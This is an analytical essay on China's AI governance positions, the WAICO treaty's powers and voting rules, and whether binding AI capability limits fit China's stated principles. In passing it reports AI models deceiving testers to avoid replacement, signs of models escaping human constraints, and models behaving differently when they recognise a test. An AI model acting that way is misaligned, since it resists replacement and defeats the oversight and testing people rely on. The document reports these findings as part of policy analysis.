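But in the last sentence, Xi said that "in the meantime" countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. "At the same time" would be a better translation of 同时, since Xi did not present the objection as temporary. He was objecting mainly to American export controls.

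The two halves of Xi's paragraph are consistent, since a government can want people to control AI and also object when a rival uses the danger as an excuse. But Xi gave no way of telling an honest precaution from an excuse, so each government will judge for itself and will tend to judge its rivals harshly. If the United States alone stopped a model that finds software flaws from reaching foreign users, Beijing could cite the second half to object. It could cite the first half to support a treaty that forbade every state to allow the release of such a model.

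### Development and security together

The Chinese and English texts also differ on China's overall approach to AI risk. The 2023 preamble calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). Xi repeated the Chinese phrase in 2026, saying that China always holds to it, but the official English translation says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The translation conveys that safety matters a great deal, but not that it matters as much as development.

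Suppose testers find that a new model gives working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. If the texts only warned of risk, officials would only have to ask how to keep the model from being released. Because the texts give development equal weight, officials also have to ask what their country would lose by withholding it. The objection to overstretching security leads them to ask who is raising the alarm and what they stand to gain. A common rule largely answers this last question, because everyone gives up the same thing. But China's proposals don't say how much development a country should give up for security, so a ministry that wants growth can always argue that a proposed limit would sacrifice too much of it.

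Formulas matter less than how officials apply them, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". But pairing development with safety can also help safety. In a system that has long rewarded officials for economic growth, a regulator who wants pre-release testing can cite "equal emphasis" against a ministry that wants none. The idea of a bottom line also favours safety, because a minimum is not supposed to be traded away. Xi's speech therefore treats safety both as something to balance against progress and as a minimum to maintain, and a capability limit fits the second idea much better.

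### Is the worry about AI itself?

In the DigiChina collection, Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu, who directs technology research at the consultancy Eurasia Group, both noticed the new wording but drew different conclusions from it.

Arcesati finds the explicit reference to loss of control notable. Xi had used the term in January, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he applied it to AI. Even so, Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is one hint that they may. But Arcesati also points to an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before the speech, which seems to treat human control more broadly, as the preservation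 of human judgment and power in an age of AI. In that sense, a person who lets a chatbot make every decision has lost control even if the chatbot always obeys.

Lu pays more attention to the passage's position. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a brief list, but Xi put it second of four. He had also discussed AI safety at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's progress. In Lu's account, officials regulated applications while Chinese models lagged, because they saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that the models are close to the frontier, a country that wants to lead has to address concerns that others share, and foreign buyers may expect it to. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and notes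 that China still imposes few requirements on the developers of the underlying models.

Arcesati questions what Xi meant by control, while Lu tries to explain why he raised it now. Lu's explanation would still hold even if Arcesati's doubts were right, because a government can adopt the language of AI safety to win customers without sharing the fear behind it. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

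Later evidence was mixed. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that in September, after American AI companies had spent a week warning of catastrophe, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that ranked deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first among the dangers and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction. Social stability is a security minister's job, so his ranking is weak evidence about the leadership as a whole. In the same week, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that the Americans described.

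State media had also aired the stronger worry. In an interview looking back on 2025, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, asked the AI scientist Zeng Yi why people feared superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every respect. Zeng called alignment failure and loss of control the core risks, and warned that a small mismatch in goals could become catastrophic once a very capable system acted on it. Zeng also cited experiments in which existing models deceived their testers to avoid being replaced. But Zeng spoke as a scientist, and the interview did not commit the Party to this view.

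### The *Qiushi* essay

The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), went much further on 16 November 2026 in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance. It carries the name Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. *Qiushi* republished the relevant part on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), or "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

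Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of "escaping human constraints" (脱离人类约束), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Arcesati could not clearly find this worry about AI systems themselves in the speech. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI rapidly improving itself, but some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of progress in AI. Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan describes advanced agents as showing "continuous self-evolution", which favours the stronger meaning.

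*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some may take the essay for the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Both cautions seem right. The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, so the editors would hardly print such a warning if the leadership found it unacceptable. But the leadership could tolerate the warning without instructing its negotiators to act on it.

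The survival warning comes last in a list, after forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan concludes from the whole list that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. This goes further than the Initiative and the Plan, in which China never links the need for common control to harm done to other countries.

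The essay's remedies are more familiar. In the closing part, which *Qiushi* also republished on 27 November, Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross (不可逾越的安全红线). The same passage asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, supports each state's right to choose its own way of governing AI, and rejects any "single regulatory template" (单一监管模板). These demands are compatible if every state accepts the same few red lines and makes its own rules for everything else, but Qing Yuan doesn't say where the lines should run or who should draw them. The essay then repeats both halves of Xi's second observation, human control and the objection to overstretched security, almost word for word.

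Because broad agreement is unlikely while the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends beginning with subjects of "low sensitivity": climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and AI for everyday needs. These practical projects might well build trust, which Qing Yuan says export controls and exclusive groups have destroyed. But Qing Yuan also complains that international negotiations on a single standard often take years while the technology changes daily. On that timetable, governments would cooperate on low-sensitivity subjects for some time before they addressed the models that Qing Yuan says are already slipping out of human control.

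## What the World AI Cooperation Organization can decide

Qing Yuan called for red lines that no state may cross, but did not say who should draw them. WAICO is an obvious candidate, because it is the only body in China's AI proposals where governments will be able to settle a dispute by voting. Its founding treaty determines how much a vote could achieve.

### Purposes and functions

According to law professor Magliveras's review of the main articles of the WAICO Agreement, the founders set out four purposes in Article 2. They want AI that puts people first and is available to all, and more international cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment". They also want to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems.

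Article 3 lists six functions. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, support capacity building, and "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint research and open-source software, promote global governance in step with the UN's process, and work with other international organisations.

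Magliveras finds that the functions overlap with the purposes. They do on access and cooperation, but the fourth purpose, dealing with risk, has no function of its own. Members worried about a model that can design pathogens would have to raise it under "governance rules" or the UN process, both of which are broad enough to cover it. But organisations tend to hire staff and divide their budgets by function, and capacity building has its own function while dangerous capabilities do not. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN as WAICO's three priorities. On the platform, a farm ministry in Zambia might ask for software that recognises crop diseases, and a company in another member state might offer to supply it.

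Aligning governance rules means making them more alike, which is in tension with China's claim that each state may set its own. The founders may have meant something looser. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, and does not include governance rules among them. RCC brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states, and six of its members signed the Agreement. Officials who read Article 3 this way would expect WAICO to settle, for example, how an AI agent identifies itself to a foreign bank, which would not limit the agent's capabilities.

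Article 3 also confines WAICO to civilian AI, so a defence ministry's own models are outside its remit, as they are for the two new UN bodies. The harder case is a company that sells one model to hospitals and a version of it to an army. Members could agree on rules for the hospital version, but these would not cover the army's version, which would contain the same knowledge of pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids armies to make biological weapons but does not mention AI models.

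### Votes in the Council

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the founders did not define the chairperson's powers. Magliveras expects the Council to settle this in its rules of procedure. The Council may also set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the United States could attend without joining if the Council agreed.

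Under Article 7, the Council can make a valid decision only if two thirds of all members attend. It decides by consensus where it can. If members still disagree "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two thirds of those "present and voting" support it.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes against that block if all attend |
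|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, apparently by rounding down. But 13 votes out of 20 is 65 percent and one out of two is half, so neither reaches two thirds.

Magliveras's totals could still be correct if the WAICO Council, like the UN General Assembly, does not count members who abstain as voting. Thirteen votes would then be enough when one of 20 members present abstains, and one vote would be enough when one of two does. If ten of 20 abstained, seven states could decide for all 29 members. The definition of "voting" is therefore one of the more important things the Council has to write into its rules.

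China has no veto in WAICO. It asked for consensus in the 2023 Initiative but has accepted that other members can outvote it. It could probably still find the 12 allies it needs to block a proposal, because 13 votes are enough in a Council of 37 or 38. The 13 African states on SESEC's list of 37 members could also block any proposal by voting together against it, or by staying away so that the Council lacked a quorum.

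### The first three members

Because Article 15 requires only three ratifications, the Council could start work with three members while most signatories are still waiting for their parliaments to ratify. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation.

China ratified the Agreement on 6 November 2026. The Russian government published its decision to accept it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. If no other state ratified or accepted the Agreement in between, it then needed one more to do so.

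Some of the first members' decisions will be hard to undo. They would elect the first chairperson, adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and approve or refuse applications from states that had not signed. A signatory that ratified two years later would need two thirds of the votes to change these decisions if the members did not all agree. The first three members would be sensible to leave most of them until more states have joined, but Magliveras mentions no article that requires them to wait.

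*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, defends the speed of China's ratification, which came less than four months after the signing. It argues that cooperation on AI governance "cannot wait and cannot be slow" (等不得、慢不得) and that developing countries are badly under-represented in existing arrangements. But those countries gain little representation from a Council that starts without them.

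The Council cannot make decisions until the Agreement is in force. SESEC reported that the founders were still settling WAICO's leadership after the July signings. 曹 and 孙 reported that on 9 November China's foreign ministry still spoke of the "preparatory process" (筹建进程) and of moving WAICO towards "substantive operation" (实体化运行).

### Could a Council decision bind a member?

Magliveras allows that WAICO might go beyond cooperation. If it managed to produce hard law on AI, this could take the form of "legally binding principles and guidelines", without a new treaty. Magliveras asks how the UN could keep such an organisation out of its Global Dialogue, and suggests that WAICO's work would be a cornerstone if the UN's scientific panel ever had to draft a legal instrument. The panel is unlikely to be given that task, because the General Assembly has told it not to prescribe policy.

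International organisations routinely bind their members on internal business. WAICO's members, for example, must pay the annual dues once its Council has set them. But an organisation can make rules about what companies may do inside a member's territory only if its members have given it that power, expressly or by implication. The International Court of Justice accepted implied powers in 1949, when it advised that the UN could claim compensation for the killing of its mediator in Palestine, although the UN Charter does not mention such claims.

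Governments often align their rules without anyone having the power to bind them, so a similar legal argument that the Council cannot "align" governance rules unless it can bind members to them would be weak. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on AI in 2019, and governments outside the OECD have drawn on it too.

States that want an international organization to have binding powers usually write those powers into its founding document. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that departs from one must report the difference. Health regulations adopted by the World Health Organization (WHO) bind every member that does not reject them in time. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for inspectors to have access "at all times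 to all places" and lets the agency's board report violations to the Security Council.

None of the WAICO articles Magliveras describes resembles these. The Council may align, coordinate, promote and share, but Article 3 includes no power to set thresholds, send inspectors or punish breaches. A government that relied on Xinhua's assurance about "unnecessary constraints" when it signed could also fairly object if the Council later claimed the power to restrict that country's companies.

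Suppose the Council voted 26 to 12, with China opposed, to adopt a guideline against releasing any model that gives working instructions for making a pathogen. China would probably have no legal duty to follow it, and Chinese companies could still release such models. If China voted in favour, its regulators could impose the rule on Chinese companies within weeks, but the companies would then be bound by Chinese law rather than the guideline itself.

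China's vote would matter even more for a ceiling on training compute. China is the only signatory of the Agreement whose developers Epoch AI had found to have trained models with more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025. A ceiling agreed within WAICO would therefore be mostly a Chinese promise, since the other members had no models of that size to give up. The promise might be useful in a negotiation with Washington, but China has little reason to make it alone. A ban on a single dangerous ability would restrict the other members more, since it could also cover small biological models.

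WAICO could still contribute to a binding rule indirectly. The Council could sponsor a separate treaty, as the WHO did with its 2003 tobacco convention. The treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, but WAICO would give the negotiators a secretariat and a regular place to meet. Regulators could also copy a WAICO guideline into national law. This is probably the most likely way for a Council text to gain legal force, especially in countries with few AI specialists.

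World trade law might also give a WAICO standard legal weight that the Agreement does not, though this is doubtful. WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. But under the WTO's definition, an international standards body must be open to all WTO members, including Taiwan. WAICO is open to states, and Beijing is very unlikely to let Taiwan join as one.

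### Money and withdrawal

Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's annual contribution. It starts from the member's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and can consider economic development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose this model.

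In the Universal Postal Union, the top class of members has traditionally paid 50 units and the lowest ordinary class one. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members averaged three, the total would be 161 units, and China would pay about 31 percent. China would be by far the largest payer but would not cover most of the budget.

Besides dues, WAICO may accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, if the Council approves them and they do not distort its purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund WAICO, although companies have no vote in it. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it can sell services. An organisation that earns money from AI projects, matches buyers with suppliers and coordinates standards has a conflict of interest, because a strict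 standard could drive away its customers.

Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still pay what it owes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, though the departing state must explain why its supreme interests are at risk. If members ever agreed on a capability limit through WAICO, a year's warning would give other governments time to respond. But the departing state could also use the year to prepare while still complying, and with training compute growing as fast as Epoch estimates, it could go far past the limit as soon as its withdrawal took effect.

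### Who has joined and who has not

Under Article 10, any state may join. The founders set no conditions on how a country governs AI or how advanced its industry is, though applications need the Council's approval.

Most governments have not joined so far. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the Shanghai conference in July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but only 29 countries signed. SESEC's later list has 37 members, made up of 16 that it counts as Asian (including Russia), 13 African, five Latin American and Caribbean, and three European (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The Chinese foreign ministry's latest total is 38, but it did not name the additional member.

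SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. That is generous, since they have about 3.3 billion people, or about 40 percent of the world's population. More than two fifths of those people live in China.

Their share of computing power is smaller still. About three quarters of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, so the members can have no more than a quarter between them, and China has most of that. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both building very large data centres, are not on the list, so a company could avoid a WAICO rule by going there instead of to the United States.

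The membership follows China's existing partnerships closely, though not perfectly. Of the ten states that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization when it met in Tianjin in 2025, all but India have signed. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Most BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt and the Emirates are not among the 37 signatories. In South-East Asia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have signed, while Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines have not.

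No EU member has joined, nor have the United States, Britain, Japan or South Korea. Distrust of China probably keeps more Western governments away than any clash of laws. Magliveras thinks some states will never be interested, if only because they already have mandatory rules, and gives the EU as an example. Existing rules do not fully explain the EU members' absence, since the Agreement would not require them to change the AI Act. Georgia signed the Agreement after signing the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. Georgia and Serbia are also candidates for EU membership, so they would have to adopt the AI Act if admitted.

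### The welcome and the charge of dependence

The UN Secretary-General and governments that joined WAICO welcomed it mainly for the representation it offers. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres told the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution that shapes the future of global AI.

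The officials who signed suggest that many members also hope for economic gains. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Kazakhstan its minister for AI and digital development, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei sent its transport and communications minister, and Togo its minister of digital transformation, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers. But a government that expected the Council to ban dangerous models would probably have wanted its security officials closely involved.

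Critics expect the gains to go mostly to China. Brett Schaefer, who studies the UN at the American Enterprise Institute, sees WAICO as a route to dependence on Chinese technology. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative and notes that most members have limited technology of their own, but it leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

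Members could come to depend on China in several ways under the Agreement. China has by far the most to sell of any member, so a platform that matches supply with demand will often lead buyers to Chinese companies. The Secretariat is in Shanghai, and officials from small ministries may let Chinese experts draft the technical standards, which those experts could write to suit Chinese systems. None of this needs a Council vote, so the power of 13 African members to block a proposal would do little to prevent it.

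However, joining does not oblige anyone to buy Chinese products. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia still buy American chips, subject to US licences. The open-source work in Article 3 could also make it easier to change suppliers. WAICO has not yet matched a buyer with a seller, so the charge rests for now on China's record in earlier programmes. The nationality of the first head of the Secretariat, and the share of early projects that go to companies outside China, will be better evidence.

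Dependence would also affect how widely a capability limit could apply. If ministries in 30 countries used AI services running on servers in China, a Chinese rule restricting what those services could do would apply to all of them, whether or not the Council had voted on it. The rule would not affect Chinese models that the ministries had already downloaded.

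## Whether the three principles allow a binding limit

WAICO's Council probably cannot impose a cap on its members, so governments that want one would have to negotiate a separate treaty. China would then have to decide whether it could sign without contradicting its stated positions on sovereignty, equal development and the UN. A critic could use each of these three principles to argue that China could not sign.

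### Three arguments for incompatibility

The argument from sovereignty goes as follows:

1. A sovereign state has the final say over what its own companies may build.
2. A binding limit gives that say to other states.
3. China asks every country to respect the sovereignty of the others.
4. China therefore cannot support a binding limit.

The second premise is wrong if states adopt the limit by treaty, because a state exercises its final say when it ratifies. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions through the Kiel Canal to Danzig for Poland. It argued that the treaty opening the canal could not take away its sovereign right to stay neutral in a foreign war. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany in 1923, holding that "the right of entering into international engagements is an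 attribute of State sovereignty". In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported talks on an international institution "to govern AI". In doing so, China assumed much the same, because no institution could govern AI if states could never accept its rules.

However, a state consents only to what is in the treaty when it ratifies. A compute ceiling, for example, would need frequent revision as training methods improved. If a council could tighten the limit by majority vote, a state might be bound by a rule it had opposed, so the sovereignty objection is still sound against that kind of treaty.

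The argument from equal development rights also depends on its second premise:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop AI.
2. A right to develop a technology includes the right to take it as far as one's scientists can.
3. A binding limit stops them before that point.
4. A binding limit therefore violates the right.

A ceiling that binds every state is an equal rule, and it would stop the leading countries first. The second premise also goes beyond what China wrote in the Initiative. China says in the first proposal that countries should develop AI "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning the safety of society, which makes safety a condition of development. It says in another that developers should keep AI under human control at all times. Together, these sentences give no country a right to build a system it cannot control. They support a ban on such systems much better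 than they support a compute ceiling, which would also stop large systems that people could control.

Equal rules can still place unequal burdens on states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an American company automates nearly all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States because most of the chips are there. China might also get access to the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. Other countries would face few inspections but would get none of the gains unless the negotiators included them.

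The argument from UN centrality is about procedure:

1. Governments should make global AI rules mainly through the UN.
2. China wants them to decide there by consensus.
3. The UN's 193 members, including the United States, will not reach consensus on a cap.
4. No cap can therefore come about in a way that China accepts.

This may be a good forecast, but it does not show that China's principle forbids a cap. Governments can change their minds, and the UN has hosted negotiations on binding weapons treaties. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" for AI under the UN framework. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, so its choice of quotations favours cooperation. Ding promised only to discuss rules, but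 he did not treat UN centrality as a reason to avoid them.

A "main" channel also allows for other channels. China founded WAICO outside the UN. If that is an acceptable way to make a treaty on AI cooperation, it should also be acceptable for a treaty on AI limits.

Chinese commentators often combine these principles. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presents China's July submission as a demand for both equality and sovereignty. The combined objection would be that a few rich states might write and police a cap that everyone else would have to obey. That is a strong objection to such a cap, but it does not apply to one that all states could help negotiate.

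### The nuclear bargain

Some treaties already combine an equal right to a technology with a limit on it. In the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons, and the other parties promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination". The right applies only "in conformity with" the promises about weapons. Parties also promise to help one another with equipment, materials and information.

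China objected for more than two decades that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminated between states. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it could join in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, without giving up its weapons. Its accession shows that Beijing can drop a long-held objection when it sees more advantage in joining, but not that it would accept an unequal rule that put it at a disadvantage.

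A later dispute is better evidence of how China treats an equal right when safety is in doubt. Iran claimed that Article IV entitled it to enrich uranium. In July 2006 China voted for a Security Council resolution demanding that Iran suspend enrichment, including research and development, and that inspectors verify the suspension. The demand worked much like a conditional halt. China went on defending Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so it evidently thought a state could keep a right while others restricted its use. But China gave up nothing itself by voting to restrain Iran.

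The comparison with AI is weak in several respects. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. No similar measurement separates a model that helps doctors from one that helps someone make a pathogen, because one model can do both. Even the nuclear boundary is imperfect, since about nine tenths of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches 20 percent. Similarly, a developer could train a model to just below a compute ceiling and then improve it with a little further training or better software.

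Inspectors also track nuclear material by the kilogram, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them over a network and leave the original in place, so counting the original doesn't show whether copies exist. In the 1960s governments owned or closely supervised most of the nuclear industry, whereas private companies now train most of the leading AI models.

### The chemical bargain

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for an AI limit because it imposes the same ban on every party. China was among the roughly 40 states that negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and the UN's full membership then endorsed it in the General Assembly without a vote. China signed it in January 1993 and was among the original parties when it took effect in April 1997.

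Some chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and the types and quantities a state holds must match a permitted purpose. For the most dangerous chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, it also limits every state, China and Malta alike, to one tonne for research, medicine and protection.

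The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass laws that bind its companies, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants. Private ownership therefore does not rule out a treaty limit. Plant managers can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and AI companies might accept similar arrangements to protect their model weights. A member state may also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The other state may not refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. By joining, China formally accepted inspections far more intrusive than anything it has proposed for AI, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

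Article XI protects economic and technological development. It bars parties from keeping restrictions on trade with one another that are incompatible with the convention and would hamper peaceful chemistry. Yet the Australia Group, made up of about 40 mostly Western governments, still coordinates controls on chemical exports. In October 2023, days before Xi announced the AI Initiative, developing countries and China protested together. Their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2023) calls Article XI "one of the core objectives" of the convention and asks for an end to discriminatory restrictions such as "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase China also used in the Initiative.

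The statement also refers to 2007 proposals for carrying out Article XI and complains that the OPCW had moved money out of its programme for helping developing countries. Twenty-six years after the convention took effect, China was still disputing export controls, but it had not used the dispute as a reason to leave or to refuse inspections. A development clause can therefore make a ban easier to accept without settling the dispute over export controls.

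In other passages, China and its partners accept ideas that a binding limit on AI would need. They call the OPCW "the competent international organization to verify" compliance, and reject accusations based on media reports or unsubstantiated claims by private groups. For AI, Beijing would presumably want more than an American company's test results before it accepted that a Chinese model had exceeded a limit. China and its partners also urge every remaining state to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and say that states outside it should "not derive any benefit therefrom". The convention forbids parties to supply the most dangerous chemicals to those states. China has thus accepted that a treaty may disadvantage states that never joined it.

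Nerve agents are easier to ban than AI abilities because they have very few civilian uses. Chemists can identify a nerve agent from a sample, whereas testers have to get a model to reveal a dangerous ability, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test. Updating the rules is also slow. The OPCW's members added the Novichok nerve agents to their list of the most dangerous chemicals in November 2019, 20 months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

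### Limits that Chinese scientists have signed

Some prominent Chinese scientists have already supported limits much like those a treaty would contain. They did so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Yoshua Bengio were among its founders.

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its five red lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators. The scientists want governments to register models and training runs above a set level of computation or capability.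 They also want access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit finds a country's rules adequate.

Restricting market access in this way is a penalty, and it could fall on countries that never agreed to the standards. Nevertheless, the signatories include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI governance; and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. According to IDAIS, the organiser, Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the statement. Keeping to the red lines may be harder than signing up to them. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not cross the red line on self-improvement if people approved and assisted each step, but their assistance would mean less as the model did more of its own training.

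Six months later, in Venice, the scientists described something closer to a conditional halt. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) recommends early-warning thresholds, levels of ability which suggest that a model may cross or come close to a red line. A developer whose model passes one would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training. In the longer term, the scientists want an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". Fu and Xue signed this statement as well.

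Scientists meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for "global verifiable red lines" on what AI systems may do, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that they warned of evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape control. The signatories included two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the government. The meeting ended on 25 July, and the Action Plan, published the next day, contains no red lines.

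The London meeting in 2026 had a narrower focus, on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expect people with little technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and ask states to coordinate prevention through better safeguards and testing. By Tsinghua's account, the declaration puts less weight on banning systems than the Beijing statement did.

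The campaign with the widest public support started at the UN. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), released on 22 September, asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Ya-Qin. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, Zhipu's international brand, have also signed. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, since Magliveras found in August that the UN was not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

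The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of limits without endorsing particular ones, and many of the examples restrict how people use AI. One would ban the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. All 193 members of UNESCO, including China, accepted such a ban in a non-binding recommendation in 2021. A binding ban would interfere with how the Chinese state governs at home much more than a ban on self-copying systems would. China's sovereignty principle is therefore a greater obstacle to some limits on use than to limits on capability.

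Another possible limit would prohibit building any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it. This is close to China's official wording. According to MIRI, China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

These scientists are well connected but do not speak for the government. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, and Concordia AI reports that an official of China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed the government's support for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions, since the leadership's immediate priority is economic growth through AI.

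### Who draws the line

Scholars in China who discuss limits in terms of sovereignty or development mostly object to who sets them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that "safety case", "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy that protect certain companies and give export controls "a respectable name". Yet Dong, who works at Tsinghua's security centre, considers the cyber, biological and chemical risks genuine and wants models rigorously tested for dangerous abilities before release. The Chinese signatories in Venice also asked for safety cases and thresholds, so some in Beijing accept the idea when Chinese experts have helped to write the terms.

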